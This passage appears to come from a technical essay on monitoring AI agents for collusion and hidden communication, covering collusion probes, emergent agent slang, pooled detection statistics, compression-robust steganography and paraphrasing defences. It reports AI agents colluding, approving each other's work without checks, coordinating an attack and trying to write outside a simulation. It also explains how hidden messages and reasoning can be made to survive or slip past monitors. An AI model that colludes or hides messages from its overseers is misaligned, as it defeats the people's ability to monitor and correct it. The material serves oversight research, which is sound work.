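Rose and colleagues also asked language models to look for suspicious behaviour in the text of the blackjack games. A Qwen model flagged one of the 20 collusive games and none of the honest ones. When they told it to watch for card counting, it found three of the collusive games. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, flagged all 40 games when it had no information about the threat. Given a description of card counting, it flagged 19 of the 20 collusive games and nine honest ones.

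Sonnet made no mistakes when given examples of similar games, so the table talk contained enough evidence for a strong model to detect collusion if it had examples of the kind of trick to expect. But the probes had trained only on committee discussions. When Sonnet received examples from those discussions instead, it found 11 collusive games, with no false alarms.

A monitor with full logs can also check how the messages affect play. In the collusive games, the correlation between the card count and the partner's bets averaged 0.42, while for all other players it was close to zero. The monitor can run this test without decoding the table talk, but must know that the count matters. The test would have missed some attempts, because in four games the correlation was zero or negative.

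### Does the probe detect the instruction or the decision?

In the training discussions, every colluder had a secret instruction and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, without detecting whether the agent followed it. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction but refused it. A probe trained using Rose and colleagues' method could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46).

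Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe using refusers and other innocent agents that had unusual instructions as negative examples. It caught 86% of collusion attempts at a false alarm rate of 1%. But when they removed the instruction from the text the model processed, the probe's AUROC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. They trained a third probe on agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen for themselves whether to collude. Its AUROC without the instruction was 0.73, so the activations contain some trace of the decision. But it caught only 45% of collusion attempts at a false alarm rate of 1%.

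A company can find an instruction in its own logs without a probe. The probe is more useful when the instruction came from a source the monitor cannot access, or when training gave the model a collusive goal. Mohsin and Rahman trained such a goal into some agents, and the probe that mostly detected instructions separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. But its old threshold no longer worked, because at that threshold the probe flagged 21% to 28% of the honest groups.

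They also found that a simple rule could serve as a shortcut in the scoring. Flagging any group in which someone voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, but the rule could detect nothing before any votes were cast. Rose and colleagues had scored their committee runs after the vote. A monitor that raises the alarm only at that point may be too late to prevent the harm.

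Before the vote, text monitors had little evidence to use. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the target option. The best language model judge caught 25% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. Part of the probes' advantage in this test therefore came from the lack of evidence in the text rather than from monitors misreading it.

A text classifier can also outperform a probe. In an experiment by Shi and colleagues, agents began approving each other's work without proper checks, although nobody had told them to collude. On the published conversations, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than guessing, while a simple word-counting classifier reached 0.89 because the agents discussed the arrangement openly. Rose and colleagues ran the same set-up and found collusion in 229 of 480 rounds, but only two contained an explicit statement of it in the text they checked. Of their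 five detection rules, the best reached 0.73 and three did no better than chance. Some of these approvals may have been poor judgement instead of deliberate collusion.

### Slang that nobody planned

In September 2026 Emergence, an AI laboratory in New York, reported that agents living together in simulated towns had developed their own expressions. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) describes several. Agents based on models from the French company Mistral used "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times to warn each other that past behaviour would count against them. Agents based on Anthropic's models called an independent reviewer "cold hands".

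Some headlines, such as Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026), suggested secrecy. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, objects that nobody has shown the agents deliberately hid their conversations. Emergence had not told them to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. Agents that meet repeatedly and remember earlier conversations can use shared terms to avoid repeating explanations, as people do. Emergence ran each of its eight worlds only once, so the study does not show how reliably such slang appears.

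A company may have every message and still not know what the agents mean if they use slang. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) reports a remark by Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, that observability is not the same as understandability.

A monitor can use the log and replays to distinguish language drift from concealment. The log shows who first used "cold hands", in what context, and how others picked it up. The monitor can then replace the phrase with "independent reviewer" and replay the conversation. If the recipient acts as before, the phrase was probably shorthand. A change in behavior may mean the phrase carried another meaning, but the monitor needs several replays because a model's answers vary by chance. Anwar and colleagues' steganographic gap offers a similar check, because open slang should help a capable outside model with the full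 log almost as much as it helps the recipient.

AI agents coin new expressions too often for monitors to treat each one as a warning sign. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli et al., 2026) tracked names coined in about 2.56 million messages from simulated towns, simpler grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names in every setting, but few spread. Those that spread through a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals. In one town, however, agents coined a burst of names after an attempt to write outside the simulation, so a sudden increase in new names may be worth investigating.

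Separate populations also settled on different conventions in follow-up experiments. A detector trained on one group's messages may therefore flag another group's ordinary messages, the agent version of cover-source mismatch. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for studying how communication between agents evolves. Such experiments could show how much agents' language changes when they aren't hiding anything, but a company would still need examples from its own agents and tasks.

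Pooling makes the problem worse. Suppose a detector's readings on innocent messages average 0 in the first week, with a standard deviation of 1. New slang then raises the average to 0.1, too small a change to notice in a single message. Over 1,000 independent messages, the total rises by 100, or about three standard deviations, and the messages as a group appear to contain hidden communication. The monitor can update its baseline for normal language every week, but then a hidden code that develops slowly may also become part of the baseline.

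### Pooling by pair, task and time

*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in tests can set up covert channels that a monitor misses if it checks each message separately. A monitor should therefore also combine evidence across messages. Pooled detection does this for images from one sender, but evidence from agent logs can be grouped in several ways.

Grouping messages by pair of agents makes sense because a hidden message needs a recipient. If two agents share a code, evidence of it should accumulate in their conversations with each other and be weaker elsewhere. The number of pairs makes this difficult, since 100 agents form 4,950 pairs and 1,200 agents form 719,400. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per pair, the larger group would produce about 719 false alarms.

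A code may also have more than two users. Mohsin and Rahman adapted a scan statistic, a tool for finding unusual clusters on maps, to search for a group of any size. For each possible group of $k$ agents out of $n$, it calculates

$$S=\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}}\,\bigl(m_{\text{in}}-m_{\text{out}}\bigr)$$

where $m_{\text{in}}$ is the group's average suspicion score and $m_{\text{out}}$ is everyone else's. The square root corrects for group size. With the earlier scores of 2.1, 1.8, 0.2 and −0.1, the top two agents give 1.9, while the top one and the top three each give about 1.3, so the scan names the top two. The monitor doesn't have to try every group, because for any given size the highest-scoring agents always give the largest value. On the committee task the scan named the colluders exactly, but the scores came from the probe that mostly detected the instruction.

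Normal language differs between tasks, much as processing differs between photographs. Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committee decisions and code review. It still ranked groups almost perfectly, but a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% false alarms in one direction and 4.0% in the other. A company can correct this by setting a new threshold on innocent logs from the new task, without examples of collusion. It can then combine evidence from several tasks if it first compares each message with what is normal for that message's task.

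Pooling over time helps if agents exchange a little hidden content in every conversation. If they collude only once in a long while, adding up all their messages buries the evidence, and the highest single reading works better. Rose and colleagues show that neither approach is best in general. They also describe a way to check a growing log after every round, related to Wald's sequential test. The monitor starts with $W_0=1$ and updates

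$$W_t=W_{t-1}E_t$$

where $E_t$ is a measure of the evidence in round $t$ that averages at most 1 for innocent agents, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The probability that $W_t$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ for an innocent group is then at most α. For a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor raises the alarm at 1,000. If collusion multiplied the total by 1.5 in each round, this would take 18 rounds.

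Rose and colleagues left large-scale tests of this method to later work. Its guarantee depends on knowing how innocent agents behave, so the guarantee can fail if their language drifts. Mohsin and Rahman tested a simpler live alarm based on each agent's latest score. It caught 93% of attempts during the discussion, with false alarms in 0.8% of innocent groups. It usually went off in the round when the secret instruction arrived, so this result does not show how well evidence of a subtle code would accumulate.

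### When most agents are copies

To find a guilty sender, Pevný and Ker assume that most users are innocent and that their behaviour varies independently. Groups of agents can break both assumptions. In the Hugging Face incident, 700 of the 1,200 agents coordinated the attack. A method that treats the majority as normal might therefore have singled out the uninvolved agents as suspicious.

Copies of one model also share habits from training. If they all learned the same way of hiding messages, none would stand out from the others. An innocent agent based on another model might stand out because it writes differently. Grouping agents by model before comparing them removes this false alarm, but it cannot reveal a habit that every copy shares.

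Adding more copies provides less new evidence than adding more independent senders. If the readings of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over n copies is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

where σ² is the variance of a single reading. With a correlation of only 0.1, the average over 100 copies is about as precise as one over nine independent agents. Even with a million copies, it would never be more precise than an average over ten. A monitor that assumes independence will therefore be far too confident in its alarms.

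Slang adds to this correlation. Downes (2026), in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, notes that the Emergence agents used less slang in towns that mixed agents based on different models. Imitation can also make agents look coordinated without any agreement between them. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examined 1,201 usernames that agents chose on a wiki. If a fifth of the last 30 names contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used it too.

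Agents can share a vocabulary for reasons other than contact with one another. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) studies Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and attributes differences in language between its communities to agents joining groups that suit them. A monitor that compares each agent with its own community would raise fewer false alarms over such differences, but it could miss a community whose members all hide messages.

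When agents are copies of the same model, a company can start new copies on the same task, keep them out of contact with the group, and use their messages as innocent examples. Image analysts never had this advantage. Because the model and the task are the same, any difference between the two sets of messages must come from chance or from what the agents have read and remembered. The monitor still has to work out whether that difference is slang or a hidden code. A habit that all copies learned in training will appear in both sets, so this comparison will not reveal it.

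## Rewriting messages instead of inspecting them

A company that can't tell whether its agents' slang hides a code can still change each message before delivering it. An active monitor like this can destroy a payload without finding it. The censor who changed "dead" to "deceased" in a telegram didn't need to know whether the sender was using a code. Rewriting can even work against perfectly secure hiding, because the security proofs assume a passive monitor.

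### Why recompression destroys most payloads

Many websites and messaging services act as active monitors without meaning to, because they recompress uploaded pictures. Suppose a JPEG file stores a coefficient as 5 with a step size of 10, which stands for a strength of 50. The service uses a step size of 14, so it divides 50 by 14, gets 3.57 and stores 4. A coefficient of 6 stands for 60, which gives 4.29, and the service stores 4 again. If the sender used the difference between 5 and 6 to hide a bit, recompression erases it.

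Recompression with the same step sizes also damages hidden messages. The service turns the coefficients back into pixels, rounds these to whole numbers between 0 and 255, and calculates the coefficients again. The rounding changes some of them, especially in very bright areas where values were cut off at 255. Butora, Puteaux and Bas (2022), in *Errorless Robust JPEG Steganography using Outputs of JPEG Coders*, found that the messaging application Slack recompresses pictures this way, so ordinary hiding programs do not work there. Syndrome-trellis codes add to the damage because one altered coefficient can corrupt several message bits, and a single wrong bit can make an entire encrypted message unreadable.

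A low error rate can therefore ruin most messages. *Provably Secure Covert Messaging Using Image-based Diffusion Processes* (2025) tests a method that hides messages in AI-generated pictures. After JPEG compression at quality 75, the recipient read 98.9% of the bits correctly, but only 40% of the messages arrived intact. Cropping the pictures to 509 by 509 pixels left 98.1% of the bits correct but only 3.4% of the messages intact.

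Sun and colleagues shrank stego images to 75% of their size and enlarged them again. Three of their five text-hiding methods had delivered between 74% and 92% of messages intact before resizing, and none delivered any intact afterwards. The other two had never worked reliably. But with CLPSTNet, only about 15% of the bits were wrong after resizing. If such errors are independent, each transmitted bit can still carry about 0.39 bits of reliable information, so a sender with a good error-correcting code could in principle get a shorter message through.

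### Hiding that survives recompression

A sender who knows how a service compresses pictures can design a hidden message to survive the compression. Butora, Puteaux and Bas's program runs a copy of the service's compressor before it uses a coefficient. It checks that the coefficient keeps its value through recompression, both with and without the planned change, and that the change does not disturb any coefficient it has already used. It hides nothing in coefficients that fail either check. The recipient can then read every bit, as long as the service behaves as expected.

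Robust hiding carries a smaller payload and is often easier to detect, because the program can no longer use some of the safest places to hide data. At 0.1 bits per nonzero coefficient, it lowered the average error of a rich-model detector by less than three percentage points. With larger payloads and high quality factors, the drop sometimes exceeded ten points. In a smaller test with SRNet, however, the robust version was no easier to detect in most settings.

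Services that also blur or sharpen pictures make hiding much harder. Butora and colleagues found that, at quality 95, this processing cut the maximum payload from at least 0.3 bits per coefficient to less than 0.06. With the processing, the detector's error at 0.1 bits per nonzero coefficient was only 1%. Error-correcting codes have a similar drawback, according to *Improving Robustness of TCM-based Robust Steganography with Variable Robustness* (2022), because stronger protection requires more changes to the image.

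Messages hidden in a way designed to survive compression can still get through in practice. *Robust image steganography against lossy JPEG compression* (2023) reports sending 60 small pictures through Facebook, each carrying 0.1 bits per nonzero coefficient, and recovering all 60 messages. Sun and colleagues uploaded ten pictures, each with another picture hidden inside, to three platforms. The hidden pictures survived on X and Instagram, but Facebook's compression destroyed them. Sun and colleagues then trained the hiding network on simulated Facebook compression, which reduced the average error in the recovered pictures from 73 grey levels to 16. They advise platforms to vary their compression at random so that senders cannot prepare for it.

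### Why a few altered bits can prevent a key exchange

Two parties who share no key can create one by exchanging numbers hidden in ordinary messages. In 2013, Ker and colleagues pointed out that this exchange is fragile when a monitor can alter a few bits.

Small numbers can illustrate the best-known method, Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Both parties know the prime number 23 and the base 5. The first picks a secret number, 6, and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The second picks 15 and sends the remainder for 5¹⁵, which is 19. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number and again takes the remainder after dividing by 23. Both get 2, which becomes their shared key.

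If the monitor's rewriting turns the hidden 8 into a 9, the second party gets 6 while the first still gets 2. Neither can now read what the other encrypts. Real exchanges use much larger numbers, often 256 bits or more. If each bit has a 99% chance of surviving, all 256 survive only about 8% of the time.

An error-correcting code can repair accidental damage of this kind. But parties with no shared secret must put the hidden bits where anyone who knows the method can find them, so a monitor can alter exactly those places. Rewriting is therefore especially useful before two parties have agreed on a key.

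### Cleaning what a model reads

A monitor can also deliberately remove hidden data from images. Robinette, Moyer and Johnson (2023), in *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models*, add random noise to a picture and then restore it with a diffusion model, which has learned to remove noise. This recovers the visible content but not the faint pattern that carried the payload. The monitor needs no examples of the hiding method, whereas many of the detectors in *Stego Battlefield* failed on methods they had not been trained on.

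Robinette and colleagues count a picture as clean only if its correlation with the original is at least 0.95 and the correlation between the recovered secret and the true one is at most 0.30. Their program met both conditions for three hiding methods on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. But the secrets were also pictures, and a short text stored with a lot of repetition might survive damage that ruins a picture. *SUDS* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the program, reports that cleaning also made an image classifier much more resistant to poisoned training data.

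A program can easily clean text of a payload made of invisible characters by deleting them, although deleting every invisible character would damage text in languages such as Khmer. If an instruction is hidden on a web page in plain words, a faithful paraphrase of the page will preserve it, and a model that reads the paraphrase may still obey it.

### Paraphrasing by a trusted model

A second model can remove a payload from the wording of a text by paraphrasing the text. Anwar and colleagues wrote instructions telling such a paraphraser to keep every fact and nuance but replace the word choices, sentence structure, punctuation and spacing. An acrostic like the ones in Karpov's tests would probably not survive, because the new sentences would begin with different letters.

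Paraphrasing can stop a model from using hidden reasoning only if the model continues from the paraphrase. Rewriting only the copy the user sees would leave the original reasoning available to the model.

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much hidden information paraphrasing leaves. They used programs and language models, including GPT-4, to hide random messages in answers by six methods, such as invented acronyms, a choice of opening sentence and adapted watermarks. GPT-3.5 paraphrased the answers, and a decoder that knew the method tried to recover the messages. If the decoder recovers an n-bit message intact with frequency f and otherwise learns nothing, the capacity in bits is

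$$C=n+f\log_2 f+(1-f)\log_2(1-f)-(1-f)\log_2(2^n-1)$$

For example, a 30-bit message that arrives intact one time in 20 counts as about 1.2 bits. This underestimates the capacity if damaged messages still contain useful information, but two other estimates were similar.

Paraphrasing almost always left less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Three bits are enough to pick one of eight options, and a kilobyte is roughly 170 words. Roger and Greenblatt concluded that so little capacity would make encoded reasoning mostly useless. But at the same rate, 100 kilobytes of reasoning could carry 300 bits, more than enough for a 128-bit encryption key. The figure also comes from tests on 2023 models, and none of the hiding methods had been trained against the paraphraser.

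The invented acronyms showed that a hidden message can get through when the decoder detects it and the paraphraser doesn't. If each detects the message independently with probability q, the capacity is about nq(1−q) for an n-bit message, which is 7.5 bits when n is 30 and q is one half. A second check that penalised suspicious-looking answers reduced this leak, but acronyms chosen to pass the check still carried about 2 bits per answer.

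Paraphrasing hardly affected the quality of answers to mathematics questions, but reduced it by 8% on a broader set of instructions. Roger and Greenblatt also describe using paraphrasing as a test. If a model's accuracy depends on reasoning hidden in its wording, paraphrasing should lower it. Earlier experiments on mathematics and logic problems had found no such drop, so the models of that time were probably not hiding reasoning there.

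### StegoGuard-LM: detection and rewriting together

A monitor can save effort by rewriting only the messages that a detector flags, but then the rewriting is only as good as the detector. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *StegoGuard-LM*, tested both steps together on answers from two small language models. They hid messages in three ways:

- **Token choice.** At each step, a key divides the eight likeliest tokens into two groups, one for 0 and one for 1. This hides one bit per token.
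- **Synonyms.** Swapping words hides between one and four bits in an answer.
- **Invisible characters.** Two zero-width characters stand for 0 and 1 and hide eight bits.

The detector used two other language models to measure, among other things, how predictable an answer was and whether it addressed the question. If the detector flagged an answer, a small model called Gemma rewrote it. A separate scanner looked for invisible characters, and a program deleted any it found. The main test used 104 innocent answers and three stego versions of each, on topics that the detector had not seen in training.

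| Outcome, out of 104 | Treat every answer | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-choice messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym messages stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Invisible-character messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Innocent answers altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

Rewriting stopped nearly every synonym message it was applied to, but the cautious detector flagged only one for rewriting. This problem was not visible in the detector's overall AUROC, which was 0.90 for all three methods together. The AUROC was only 0.73 for synonym substitution, which changes few words and leaves the text almost as predictable as before.

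A message counts as "stopped" if the decoder did not recover all of it, so part of it could have survived. This seems unlikely for token-choice messages, because when the decoder returned any bits after rewriting, 49.6% of them were correct, about what guessing would give.

The cautious setting, which aimed for false alarms on 1% of innocent answers, would suit a monitor whose alarms lead to accusations. A false alarm does less harm if it only leads to a paraphrase. If hidden messages are rare, nearly all the text rewritten will be innocent at any setting, so whoever runs the monitor has to decide how much of that rewriting is acceptable. The sensitive setting did not flag two thirds of the innocent answers, but it also missed 32 of the 104 synonym messages.

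Dimgba and Williams estimated the loss of meaning with a similarity score that gives unchanged text a 1. In a follow-up with 48 innocent answers, the average was 0.987, but 32 of the answers had not been rewritten and so scored 1. The 16 rewritten answers averaged 0.960, with a low of 0.924. Gemma, the model that did the rewriting, also calculated these scores. Nobody checked whether the new versions were still factually correct, and a high similarity score can't rule out a changed date or a missing "not".

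The follow-up also let the sender react to failure over four rounds. In the last round, a sender who could switch between token choice and synonyms delivered 19 bits across the 48 answers, while one who never changed method delivered 10. The gain came from only six answers and was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Dimgba and Williams found no clear benefit from varying the rewriting at random. But their sender chose from a fixed list and did not try to predict the rewriting, so the experiment did not test the advantage that Sun and colleagues expect from random compression.

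### Content that rewriting has to preserve

A paraphraser is supposed to keep a message's meaning, so it also keeps a payload hidden in that meaning. Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that such payloads survive ordinary paraphrasing better than payloads hidden in the wording, although a paraphraser targeted at the features that carried the payload removed much of the hidden information. To target those features, the monitor needs to know something about the hiding method, which rewriting was meant to make unnecessary.

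In Anwar and colleagues' experiment with loan applications, the summaries conveyed the applicant's nationality through a positive or negative tone. Their instructions for a paraphraser include preserving tone, so paraphrasing could leave that signal intact. In the knapsack problem, GPT-5.5 encoded its hidden record in its choice of items, and a paraphraser that changed those choices would also change the visible reasoning.

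Code and numbers leave even less room for rewording. In one of Roger and Greenblatt's examples, the order of two function calls might encode one hidden bit. A paraphraser can swap the calls only if it understands the program well enough to know the order doesn't matter. A large prime number in a cryptographic program could hide many bits, and a weak model may be unable to produce another suitable prime. Roger and Greenblatt suggest limiting such choices in advance, for example by requiring primes from a common software library and a strict coding style.

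Where exact values matter less, small random changes may be enough. In Claude Fable 5.1's picture of stars above a lake, each star's height encoded a letter, with five units between one letter and the next. Moving every star up or down by a random distance of up to ten units would change about three quarters of the letters, but the picture would look much the same.

### Trusting the model that rewrites

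A paraphraser that can decode the hidden message could pass it on in new words. A copy of the sender is a risky choice because it may have learned the same code in training. Roger and Greenblatt therefore recommend a model too weak to decode and preserve the message. In 2023, using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase GPT-4's output added about 5% to the cost and 50% to the waiting time. But a weak model may also distort a difficult argument, and this loss of quality could grow if the strongest models become much more capable than the ones developers trust.

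The paraphraser can also add hidden content, as the dolphin-loving teacher model did in Gisler and colleagues' experiments. A developer who cleans training data with a paraphraser may remove one model's traits and introduce another's. Keeping the original texts lets the developer compare student models trained on each version, and preserves evidence of any hidden message that the paraphrase erased.
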